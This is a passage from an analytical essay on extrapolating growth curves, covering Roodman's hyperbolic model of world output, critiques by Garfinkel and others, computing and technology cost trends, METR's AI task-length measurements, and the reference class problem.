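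Roodman solves the equation by tracking Y⁻ᴮ instead of Y. This quantity shrinks as output grows, and output becomes infinite when it reaches zero. With output in billions of dollars, it was about 0.00206 in 2019. On his estimates it falls by about 0.0000723 a year on average, so it reaches zero in 28 or 29 years. This gives the median date of 2047. The shocks to this quantity also get smaller as it approaches zero, so they can hardly reverse its decline. In the model, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

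Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make an explosion possible but not inevitable, but it made a large difference only to runs that start in the distant past. Of the twenty simulated histories he plots from 10,000 BCE, one explodes by 3000 BCE and others still haven't by 5000 CE. Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 such runs. This is weaker evidence of a good fit than it seems, because it isn't hard to stay near the middle of such a wide range.

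The results also vary with the data. The last column gives the chance that a run starting from the first date in the series never explodes.

| Data | B | Median date, from 2019 | Never explodes, from start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE on, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | 98% |
| 1 million BCE on, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 61% |
| 10,000 BCE on, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | 15% |
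| 10,000 BCE on, every ten years after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 | Almost zero |

Roodman prefers the last version because it begins after the evolution of language and because yearly data mix short-term ups and downs into the long-run trend. Those are reasonable grounds, but the choice of version moves the date by up to three decades. Under the first version, humanity's economic takeoff was a fluke. Roodman notes that no one would be here to write about the takeoff if it hadn't happened, a point similar to Carter's argument about evolution, but he thinks the model is too incomplete to trust that far back.

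Roodman's projection is less sensitive to errors in the ancient figures than to where the series ends. When he scaled output up or down by the full margin of uncertainty, which is largest for the earliest dates, the median date of the explosion stayed between 2043 and 2050. When the series is cut off in 2000, the model gives 2031, so the next nineteen years of data delayed the projected explosion by sixteen years.

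The model gives stranger results for other series. For world population alone, B is 0.56 and the median explosion date is 2175. Kremer got about twice that B from much the same figures with a different method. For income per person, B is 1.7, and the typical run from 10,000 BCE explodes by about 6800 BCE. Roodman had warned that the model suits income per person less well, since people don't invest income per person in itself.

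### Where the model fails

To check the fit, Roodman calculates each observation's percentile in the range that the model forecasts from the previous observation. If the model is right, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one shouldn't help predict the next. The preferred version passes the test for evenness, perhaps only because it has so few data points, but fails the test for independence. If the percentiles were independent, a pattern this strong would turn up less than 1% of the time.

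The failure is easy to see in growth rates. The forecasts below follow from Roodman's published constants and output at the start of each period. The actual rates come from his data.

| Period | Forecast growth per year | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.3% | 0.04% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1950–1960 | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| 1970–1980 | 2.7% | 3.8% |
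| 1990–2000 | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.4% | 3.6% |

The model's errors stay in the same direction for long periods. Growth was far slower than the model predicts in the first millennium, faster from 1700 until the 1970s, and slower again since the 1980s. Starting from the year 1, the central forecast for output in the year 1000 is more than ten times the actual figure. With the same constants, the chance of output as low as the actual figure was about 1%.

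These forecasts use constants that Roodman fitted to the whole series. In his stricter check, he fitted the model only to the data before each observation. The figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were then all above the 90th percentile of the model's forecasts, even though the forecasts for 1870 and 1913 already took account of growth up to 1820. The four values since 1990 were all low. Roodman takes the three high values as strong evidence that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

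The runs of errors also undermine the margin around 2047. Roodman gives a 95% range of sixteen years either way for the median date, but that assumes independent shocks, which partly cancel out over time. If each shock had a correlation of 0.5 with the next, halving at each further step, the accumulated error over a long period would be about 1.7 times as large, and the 36 output figures would carry roughly as much information as twelve independent ones. The odds of 1 in 10⁶⁹ depend even more heavily on the assumption that the equation is exactly right.

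Data from after publication are a fair test of the model, but so far a weak one. The model's central forecast for 2026 is that output will be about $120 trillion and growing about 9% a year. Growth of 3% a year since 2019 would put output at about $90 trillion. That gap is only about one standard deviation, which is within what the model's shocks allow, but it would be the fifth low observation in a row.

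### How Roodman reads the infinity

Roodman takes the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that it leaves out something that will eventually matter. For example, innovations take time to spread, people change their behaviour when circumstances change, and the economy depends on energy and natural resources. When he added a stock of resources that economic activity uses up, the simulated economy took off about a thousand years earlier and then collapsed as the resources ran down.

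Roodman concludes that the human economy is less stable than standard growth theory and the last two centuries suggest. He thinks that if the old pattern continues, another economic explosion will come, most plausibly through AI, but he doesn't know whether recent slow growth is permanent or a pause of a century or so. This is a much weaker claim than a date of 2047, and the failed tests count less against it. One would expect long runs of surprises from an unstable system, but also if growth had jumped a few times for separate reasons.

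### Garfinkel's objections

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) looked for evidence that growth was already accelerating before the Industrial Revolution. He tested the claim that the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming to the twentieth century. He found very little support for it, mainly because the early data are poor. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures between 10,000 and 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in a much older book.

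The case for early acceleration depends heavily on how many people were alive in the year 1. Roodman's series has 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 168 million in the year 1 and 438 million in 1500. If population had grown as fast before the year 1 as it did from then to 1500, it would have multiplied about 600-fold over those ten thousand years. In the series it multiplied only 42-fold, so growth seems to have sped up. But if there were really 252 million people in the year 1, 50% more than in the series, growth at the later rate would give a 40-fold rise and the actual rise would be 63-fold, so the acceleration would disappear. Johansen and Sornette's figure for about the same date is higher still, at roughly 300 million.

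Garfinkel also fitted a population equation of the same general form to data up to 1700. His interval for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes exponential growth but falls just short of Roodman's 0.55. He gave the result little weight because he didn't trust the data or his simple treatment of errors.

He then turned to evidence that economists had rarely used. Archaeologists estimate past populations by counting radiocarbon-dated remains, and in several regions these counts rise quickly within a particular millennium, apparently when intensive farming began. That looks more like a jump than a gradual acceleration. Garfinkel put the chance that these data were useless for the question at about one in three. He had also used genetic estimates, but a commenter pointed out that they measure the effective size of the breeding population, which can fall while the total number of people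 rises. Garfinkel largely accepted this.

His rival account is that the Industrial Revolution was a one-off change from a slow economy to a fast one. He says most prominent economic historians favour some version of this, and gives Robert Allen's as an example. In Allen's version, trade pushed up English wages and English coal was very cheap, so it paid to invent labour-saving machines. The machines led to more growth and more research, and other countries copied them.

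One of Garfinkel's better arguments concerns where the Industrial Revolution happened. If more people produce more ideas, China should have had a large advantage over Britain, since it had similar technology and about thirty times the population. Yet China's technology barely advanced in the same period. Garfinkel also points to North and South Korea, which are alike in many other ways but whose growth rates may have differed about tenfold for much of their history. Institutions can evidently hold growth back for a long time, and perhaps something similar held back every economy before 1700.

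This counts strongly against the idea that population alone explains growth, but less strongly against Roodman's equation, which covers only the world total and allows for a lot of randomness. Garfinkel notes that in about a quarter of the model's runs from 10,000 BCE, growth takes off before the year 1. The equation is therefore compatible with an Industrial Revolution that could easily have come much earlier or later.

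### The replies

In the discussion under the post, Roodman objected that Garfinkel was mostly testing whether B equals 1, when the important question is whether it is above zero. With a B of 0.5, the growth rate rises only with the square root of output, but output still reaches infinity. Garfinkel agreed that this was the more important question and that he had mixed the two questions in places.

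Roodman also complained that Garfinkel hadn't specified a model of the errors, so it was unclear what evidence could count against the hypothesis. Garfinkel accepted this too, and said that an estimate of B significantly below 0.5 would count against it if the estimate came from accurate data for 5000 BCE to 1700, but nobody has data good enough to apply this standard.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defended continuous acceleration on other grounds. He accepted that the figures from the year 1 to 1500 were probably too noisy to use, but argued that dropping them removes evidence on both sides. The figures contain a sign that growth sped up after the year 1, but they also provide some of the best evidence against continuous acceleration, because growth in that period was slower than such a model implies. He relied instead on the obvious speed-up over longer periods and on the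 record since 1500, in which growth clearly accelerated. He argued that three simple exponentials fit that record badly and need more constants than Roodman's equation.

Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting several centuries could produce the same record after 1500. He added that the spread of maize and potatoes from the Americas probably caused much of the early population growth, which looks more like a one-off event than part of a trend.

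They also disagreed about what could cause a jump. Garfinkel listed seven ways industrial economies differ from farming ones, including energy sources, education and organised research. Christiano answered that a long list makes a jump less likely unless something made all the items change together, because independent changes would average out into a smooth curve. Garfinkel thought the items did change at about the same time, partly because some changes caused others, though he admitted that historians' accounts of how this happened are never fully satisfying.

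The economic historian Anton Howes added that each improvement runs into diminishing returns. The first farms to replace ploughs with tractors gain much more than the last ones. Growth looks exponential only when such improvements follow each other closely. He also pointed out that a brilliant advance in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have raised total output, because nearly everyone farmed.

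The practical disagreement was small. Christiano said he concludes only "maybe, maybe not" from history about a coming acceleration, and that he doesn't trust the dates or probabilities from Roodman's model because it ignores correlations between shocks. Garfinkel said that if growth has jumped twice before, a forecaster with no other information should give better than even odds to at least one more jump. Roodman thought the jumps might well be real, and possibly all in the past, but he had seen no simple equation that produces them from the state of the economy.

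Garfinkel seems right about the period before 1500, because the data can't show whether growth was accelerating then. Much of the apparent length of a trend that starts in 10,000 BCE therefore comes from guesswork. But his preferred alternative rests mostly on historians' judgement that the industrial economy was different in kind from earlier economies. Both sides can rely on the fact that growth is much faster than it was a few thousand years ago, and that most of the measurable change came after 1500.

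### What the model can say about AI

Some people have considered using Roodman's model to estimate when advanced AI will arrive. They reason that the trend points to explosive growth soon, that only AI could plausibly cause it, and that AI must therefore be near. Davidson thinks this inference is a mistake. However, his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation where Roodman also worked, found no good economic reason to rule out transformative AI this century.

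One of his reasons is that the model starts from the wrong growth rate. Because it bases growth on the level of output, it implies that the economy was already growing by about 7% a year in 2020, when the recent average was about 3.5% and the leading economies were growing by about 2%. In such a model the early doublings of the growth rate take the longest, so starting one or two doublings ahead means reaching high growth rates much sooner. Roodman's version reaches 30% growth a year in about 2043. When Davidson forced it to start at 3.5%, that date moved to about 2075, and with a 2% start it moved to about 2110 or later. He doesn't claim that the adjusted versions are better, since recent growth may have been unusually slow, but he would give them more weight for the next few decades.

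His other reason is that the link from more output to more people, which Kremer's model used to explain the acceleration, has not held since about 1880. He prefers models in which technology improves only as fast as the number of researchers allows and each improvement is harder than the last. These models can explain both the early acceleration and the steady growth since 1900, and they suggest slower growth once population levels off.

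AI could restore the link if more output could buy more artificial researchers. In that case Davidson would expect growth to accelerate again, and something like Roodman's model would become relevant. But the model assumes that the link has held all along, so it can't predict when AI will restore it. This is probably the strongest objection to using the curve to forecast when growth will accelerate, because it would still apply if every historical figure were accurate.

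Karnofsky had cited Roodman's projection in his case about this century. In *A note on historical economic growth* he considers how much of that case would survive if the long acceleration were not real. His best guess is that the data fit an acceleration reasonably well but ambiguously. He uses the pattern partly to support growth theory, in which automating both research and production leads to explosive growth. Without the pattern, he would still have the theory, but his case would be somewhat weaker. He also uses it to answer people who say that an AI-driven boom would depart from a history of constant growth and so needs exceptionally strong evidence. A history of separate jumps in growth would answer them nearly as well. On his account, the past mainly shows that growth rates can change a great deal, and the argument that AI would change them again comes from theory.

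### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) looked for signs of a singularity in the modern American economy rather than in the long-run curve. The cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. That doesn't have to speed up the whole economy, because people also need goods such as food, and production also needs labour, energy and materials. The effect on growth depends on how easily information can replace these other goods and inputs.

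Suppose productivity grows by 50% a year in information and by 1% in everything else, and information makes up 10% of spending. Overall growth is then 5.9%. As information gets cheaper, people might buy so much more of it that its share rises to half and growth rises to 25.5%. Or they might buy only a little more, so that its share falls to 1% and growth drops to 1.5%.

Nordhaus tested this with American consumer spending in 89 categories from 1929 to 2012. The categories whose prices fell fastest generally took a shrinking share of spending, whereas an approaching boom would require consumers to spend a growing share on the fast-improving parts of the economy. From this and his tests on production, he concluded that a singularity is not near.

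The consumer test is fairly indirect, because by Nordhaus's analysis changes in what people buy can raise growth but can't make it unbounded. Unbounded growth would require firms to be able to replace labour and other inputs with information capital. His consumer data also end in 2012, and a machine that could do most human work would itself change how easily one input or product can replace another. But unlike a date from a fitted curve, his tests provide new evidence every year, as he intended. If machines start to replace labour on a large scale, information capital's share of production should rise.

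## Computers, other technologies and AI task length

By his own rule, Kurzweil can't get a date from his milestone chart, so he takes 2045 from a different curve, which shows how much computing a fixed sum of money buys. One version plots calculations per second per $1,000 from 1900 to 2010. He treats the whole curve as one law that held while engineers moved from mechanical calculators to vacuum tubes, transistors and microchips. *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) makes the same case, arguing that each kind of hardware follows its own S-curve and that neither the Great Depression nor the world wars meaningfully changed the long-term path.

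In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reports that it couldn't find the data behind Kurzweil's chart or tell whether he had adjusted for inflation. Nordhaus published a longer series along with its data, and the trend in that series changes markedly around the Second World War.

### A break in 1944

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared 253 computing devices with calculation by hand. Between 1850 and 2006, the inflation-adjusted cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion, nearly all of it after the Second World War. His test for a change in the trend put the break in 1944, though neighbouring years fit almost as well. The table converts his estimates into halving times for the cost.

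| Period | Years for the cost to halve |
|---|---|
| Before 1945 | Over 100 |
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 |

The first figure is very uncertain, and a halving time of about thirty years would also fit the data. Nordhaus considers only 12 of his 32 pre-1940 technologies reasonably well documented, and estimates for some early machines differ by a factor of three. Over several decades, an error of that size changes the growth rate by two or three percentage points a year, which is far too little to hide growth of 40%. He also switched from speed of addition to broader tests at about the time of the break, but addition speed alone gives nearly the same growth between 1900 and 1978. Calculators were not far ahead of older methods by the end of the war. In a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion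 beat the US Army's best local operator of an electric calculator in four of five rounds.

A change of regime therefore describes this series better than one smooth law. In Kurzweil's model the growth rate itself grows exponentially, so the halving time should keep getting shorter. In Nordhaus's figures the halving time drops to a year and a half, lengthens for thirty years and then drops again. These changes also match the arrival of new hardware poorly. Transistors reached computers in the mid-1950s without any visible effect on the growth rate, and the slowest decade since the war came just after the first microprocessors. Nordhaus couldn't explain that slowdown. New kinds of hardware seem to have kept costs falling, as Kurzweil argues, but only the move to electronics clearly changed the pace immediately.

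### Six series of records

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, put the same question to six other series. These cover data storage, bandwidth and speed of calculation, each in physical terms and per dollar, and five of them start in the nineteenth century. Each series includes only record performances. Nagy and colleagues fitted the equation

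y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

where y is performance, t is the date, and α and β set the position and steepness of the curve. The constant λ sets its shape. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an exponential, and when λ is negative it is a hyperbola with a singularity date, like von Foerster's curve for population. In all six series λ was significantly below zero, so Nagy and colleagues could reject steady exponential growth.

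They could not say what should replace the single exponential. Two exponentials joined at a break also fitted all six series significantly better than one. On a score that penalises extra constants, the joined exponentials beat the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the hyperbola beat Kurzweil's double exponential in four, but the differences were too small to settle which curve was best. The singularity dates were too uncertain to be useful. The six series also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because the physical and per-dollar measures describe much the same machines.

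Nagy and colleagues don't trust the broken line for forecasting, because an analyst who allows one break has no reason to rule out another. The choice of curve matters a great deal for forecasts, since the curves are close together over the period with data but diverge widely within a few decades.

Some computer hardware was already improving more slowly by then. Processor clock speeds stopped growing exponentially in 2004. Kurzweil's 2005 book had used an industry forecast to extend that trend to 2016, and actual speeds fell well short. Memory chip capacity quadrupled every three years for two decades, then doubled every two years from 1998, and doubled only once between 2006 and 2010. Hard drive prices rose after floods in Thailand destroyed factories in 2011, then stayed fairly flat for some time. But computing per dollar, the measure Kurzweil cares about most, was still growing exponentially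 when MIRI checked.

MIRI also found that Kurzweil uses the word "exponential" loosely. When the researcher Ilkka Tuomi disputed his claims about exponential trends in computing, Kurzweil compared a machine he had used at MIT in 1967, which cost several million dollars and ran a quarter of a million instructions per second, with one that had cost him $2,000 and ran a billion. The comparison shows that growth was enormous, but it can't show that growth was exponential, because other rising curves also fit two points.

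### Forecasting other technologies from their past

Computing is also an unusually successful technology, so it may not be typical. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues widened the reference class to 62 technologies, including chemicals, solar panels, beer and computer memory. They compared six formulas by hindcasting, a hold-out test repeated many times. For each technology, they chose a past year, fitted each formula to the data up to that year, forecast the cost in later years and measured the errors.

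Two simple formulas did best. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. Under a generalised Moore's law, it falls by a fixed percentage each year. Wright's law was slightly more accurate. Nordhaus's formula, which combines the two, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

The two laws nearly tied because production itself tended to grow exponentially. If total production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by 20% every three years, which is also the pattern Moore's law would predict. Jessika Trancik, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that one wouldn't necessarily expect production to grow so regularly (*Moore's law found to apply beyond transistors*). In a later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological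 progress?* (2017), the two laws' forecasts were usually wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts.

Which law is right matters for the argument from acceleration because, if progress depends on production, it will slow when production stops growing, much as chips kept improving only while firms put in more people and money. The data can't show which law is right, since production rarely stopped growing. But neither law involves acceleration. Nagy and colleagues found that most technologies improve at a roughly constant percentage rate, and the clearest exception they mention is information technology over very long periods.

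Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how large the errors in such forecasts can be, using 53 technologies with clearly falling costs. Costs fell at rates ranging from about 1% a year for carbon black, a material used in tyres, to 57% a year for DNA sequencing (84% on the paper's logarithmic scale).

| Technology | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|
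| DNA sequencing | 10 months |
| Hard drives | 14 months |
| Transistors | 17 months |
| Computer memory | 18 months |
| Laser diodes | 23 months |
| Solar panels | 7 years |
| Median of all 53 | 10 years |
| Milk (US) | 35 years |

The first five fell in cost much faster than the other 48, none of which halved in cost in less than about six years. Kurzweil's favourite example therefore comes from the extreme end of the distribution.

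Farmer and Lafond assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock, and that the effects of shocks last. If a forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes, the squared error τ years ahead grows roughly in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from the shocks that accumulate over the forecast period. The second comes from a small error in the estimated trend, which is added again every year. When the trend is estimated from five yearly changes, the typical error twenty years ahead is about ten times the error one year ahead.

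Farmer and Lafond checked this against 6,391 forecasts made from past data, and the errors grew about as predicted. But to match the size of the errors, they had to assume that a shock in one year partly carries over into the next. Without that assumption, the predicted squared errors were about half as large as the actual ones. More than eleven years ahead, costs tended to fall a little more slowly than forecast, though few of the series were long enough to test this. The fastest-improving technologies also had the most erratic costs.

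Solar panels, which cost 82 cents per watt in 2013, show how wide the margins are. Using 33 years of past changes, the method gives a central forecast of about 15 cents for 2030, with a 95% range from roughly 2 cents to $1.20. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. So an established trend is a useful guide for a decade or two, provided the forecaster accepts margins like these. These results support extending a steady exponential but not an acceleration, because almost all of the 53 series were too short to reveal one.

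### Technologies missing from the data

Both groups used the series they could find. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten unbroken years of figures for both cost and production, which excluded any technology that failed after three years or never sold. This creates survivorship bias, because only the successes are counted.

Suppose engineers launch 100 new technologies. Fifty disappear within ten years, ten survive without getting cheaper, and forty get 7% cheaper every year. Someone who later collects long cost series will find only the fifty survivors, and most of those improved steadily. But a technology in its first year had only a 40% chance of doing so.

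Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that weren't clearly improving. These included crude oil, American corn and nuclear power, which had become more expensive. The choice is reasonable because they wanted to study improving technologies. But they judged improvement over each whole series, including the years they then forecast, and a forecaster halfway through a series couldn't have known which technologies would qualify. They report that their basic results barely changed when they left out various parts of the data.

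One way to keep failures in the sample is to start from a list drawn up in advance. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* does this with the breakthrough technologies that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* picked, and rates the magazine's forecasts as poor.

Survivorship bias is a serious problem for anyone who uses computers to show how technology in general behaves, because computers are among the technologies that did best. Sharov made a similar selection with genomes by following only the best-performing groups of animals. The bias matters less for a forecast made today about computers themselves, because they have already survived.

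### The length of task that AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has a much younger series on task length. Unlike the older series, it gains new points every few months, so anyone who fits a curve to it can soon check how well the curve forecasts.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, called the 50% time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an AI model. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against the time people needed, and finds the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. The curve describes one model's results and doesn't show whether progress is levelling off over the years. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes.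 This means the model succeeded on about half of the tasks that take a person that long, not that it worked for almost five hours itself.

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

| Date | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Best model | About 1 hour |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
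| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models | Up to 27 hours |

At the seven-month doubling rate, a task length of one hour in March 2025 would have grown to about seven hours by November 2026. The actual figure was nearly four times that, and the first and last rows of the table imply a doubling every 4.2 months. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Growth remained exponential, as the original trend predicted, but was much faster.

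Some of these differences come from changes in the tasks. Most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so the best models were running out of problems they couldn't solve. In January 2026 METR enlarged the set. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that this cut the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, although the estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The November update used another set, with much longer tasks, and estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Changing the tasks can by itself move the estimate by twenty days, so the rise from 89 to 110 days isn't good evidence of a slowdown.

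The horizons are less certain than the trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the line up or down on a semi-log plot without changing its slope. The slope could be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

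The exponential shape also depends partly on how progress is measured. Suppose the tasks are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale of length, and every new model solves five more of them than the last. The horizon then grows by a constant factor each time, even though the number of tasks solved rises linearly. This resembles the artefact in log-uniform lists of milestones, with the important difference that a model either completes a task or doesn't, so nobody judges in hindsight which successes were significant enough to count.

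A horizon of 27 hours also applies only to tasks with answers that METR can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests that needed more judgement. In one, AI models designed evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to how people use the chart, because many who share it imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. That conclusion needs evidence about jobs as well as about the length of software tasks.

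### Does the doubling time keep shrinking?

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Part of the model behind it allowed for superexponential growth in the time horizon, with each doubling taking about 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, all the doublings together take

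D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = 10D

If the first doubling takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite after fifty months. As well as citing data for this shape, the forecasters argued that doubling the length of a task should require fewer new skills when the task is already very long, and that an AI able to do whatever people can would have no upper limit on task length.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal criticized the model in June 2025, objecting first that the curve reaches infinity by construction. The sum above doesn't include the starting horizon, so an AI that could manage only one-second tasks would reach an infinite horizon on the same date as one that could manage hour-long tasks. titotal also objected that the curve, extended backwards, didn't match METR's earlier measurements, and that a dozen or so data points were too few to justify such a shape. The forecasters later found an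 error in how the model handled AI's contribution to research. According to a reply in *tdko's Shortform*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, correcting the error made the model fit past data much better and GPT-5 slightly worse.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defends the idea in a different form. People also fail more often at longer tasks, so the post compares AI with people's actual success rates instead of a fixed 50%. It concludes that METR's own measure doesn't yet give much support to superexponential growth, but that the comparison with people gives more. Unlike an infinite population, an infinite value on this scale has a clear meaning, which is that the AI is at least as reliable as people at tasks of every length.

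### Weak fits and later results

Whether a curve had good support when someone proposed it is a separate question from whether events later went its way.

The superexponential curve had weak support in 2025, and the first new results were evidence against it. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5's horizon at an 80% success rate was 25 minutes. A commenter noted that the *AI 2027* curve showed four hours at the end of 2025. Based on METR's 50% figure, Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon would be a little under an hour if the ratio between the two measures was the same as for GPT-5.

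But progress did speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times, and says this puts AI research several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. METR attributes most of the increase to AI's help with the research, a kind of feedback that could produce superexponential growth, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *AI 2027* was therefore right that progress would accelerate and probably right about why, but its curve was several times too high by the end of its first year.

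The S-curve that Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted in 2026 did worse, even though it closely matched past data. Its turning point was in June 2025, and a symmetrical S-curve levels off at twice its height at that point. The best models had horizons of between one and two hours in mid-2025, so the curve implied a ceiling of a few hours. By November 2026 the best models had reached 27 hours.

Cotra made a simpler forecast in January 2026. She took the long-run doubling time, shortened it a little because recent progress looked faster, and predicted a task length of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance of less than 40 hours. In March, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original estimate, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

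The published horizons are still not enough to tell whether the doubling time is shrinking steadily or dropped once and then stayed constant. Both curves in the table start at one hour in March 2025 and reach 27 hours in November 2026. Nagy and colleagues had the same difficulty with a century of computing records.

| Date | Doubling every 4.2 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
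| January 2026 | 5.2 hours | 4.2 hours |
| November 2026 | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| November 2027 | 195 hours | 700 hours |
| November 2028 | 1,400 hours | 580,000 hours |

The second curve becomes infinite in June 2029. In January 2026 the two curves were an hour apart, far less than the uncertainty in any single horizon. By November 2027 they will differ by a factor of 3.6, which METR could probably detect if it can find enough tasks that take a person several months.

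## What the cases share and where they differ

AI task length has grown faster than the first curve METR fitted to it, while world population fell far below the curve fitted to it in 1960. The table compares these two cases with the other main ones. Its counts of independent data points are rough.

| Quantity | Points and who chose them | Independent points | Curve | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
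| Milestones | 28, merged by Modis from 13 lists | Under 28; the last two come from one list | Logistic | Next milestone in 2033 | 2023, by his own count |
| Milestones | 19, Panov | Under 19 | Shrinking phases | Phases converge in 2004 ± 15 | They didn't |
| Innovations | 7,198, from one book used by Huebner | One pair of editors | Bell curve | 95% of the limit by 2038 | Needs a new edition to test |
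| Genome size | 5, Sharov | 5 at most | Exponential | Life began ten billion years ago | Unconfirmed |
| World population | 24, von Foerster and colleagues | Few before 1700 | Hyperbola | Infinite in November 2026 | Within 10% until the 1990s; 8.3 billion in 2026 |
| World output | 54, Hanson, mostly from De Long | Two jumps between human eras | Series of exponentials | New era between 1963 and 2162, depending on the method | None yet |
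| World output | 36, Roodman | About 12 | Hyperbola with random shocks | Infinite in about 2047 | Growth well below the forecast so far |
| Cost of computing | 253 devices, Nordhaus | Few good ones before 1940 | Exponential with a break in 1944 | No date | – |
| Cost of 53 technologies | Long series that Farmer and Lafond could find | Up to 53, all survivors | Steady exponential with shocks | 6,391 forecasts from past data | Errors about as large as expected |
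| AI task length | About a dozen models, METR | Fewer, since the models share one set of tasks | Exponential | About 7 hours by November 2026 | 27 hours |

Some large samples are much smaller in the third column, and Hanson's 54 points reduce to two jumps. The forecasts for the 53 technologies did well partly because they only extended a steady rate and had wide margins of error.

### One event, many classes

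Anyone who forecasts the next great change from past ones has to decide which past ones it resembles. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn pointed out that any single thing has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. His example was the chance that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption (tuberculosis), would live to sixty-one. If, say, 70% of Englishmen of fifty live that long but only 20% of people with consumption do, the estimate for Smith depends on which group is used, since he belongs to both.

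The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who took probabilities to be frequencies, advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. That works if an insurer has good records on consumptive Englishmen of fifty. Without those records, Smith belongs to two overlapping classes, neither of which contains the other, and the rule doesn't determine which to use. Narrowing the class also leaves less data, until the class contains only Smith.

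In 2007 Alan Hájek argued that people who think of probabilities as reasonable degrees of belief have the same problem, because they also need to know which facts about Smith to start from. He proposed treating conditional probability as basic. On this view, Smith has one chance of reaching sixty-one given that he is an Englishman of fifty and another given that he has consumption, but no "real" chance apart from these. This removes the puzzle about which number is true, but the insurer still has to choose one to set a premium.

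*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that the reference class problem is milder for people who make many predictions at once, although it still has no statistical solution for an individual case. A hospital that makes thousands of forecasts can check them within each overlapping group of patients and correct those that come out wrong, but nobody can do that for the next great transition in history.

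### How far the forecast moves

The next large change might count as a milestone, a general-purpose technology (one that most industries come to use, like electricity), an economic transition or one more failed prophecy. Suppose that events in a class arrive at random at a steady rate of λ a year. The chance of at least one in the next fifty years is then

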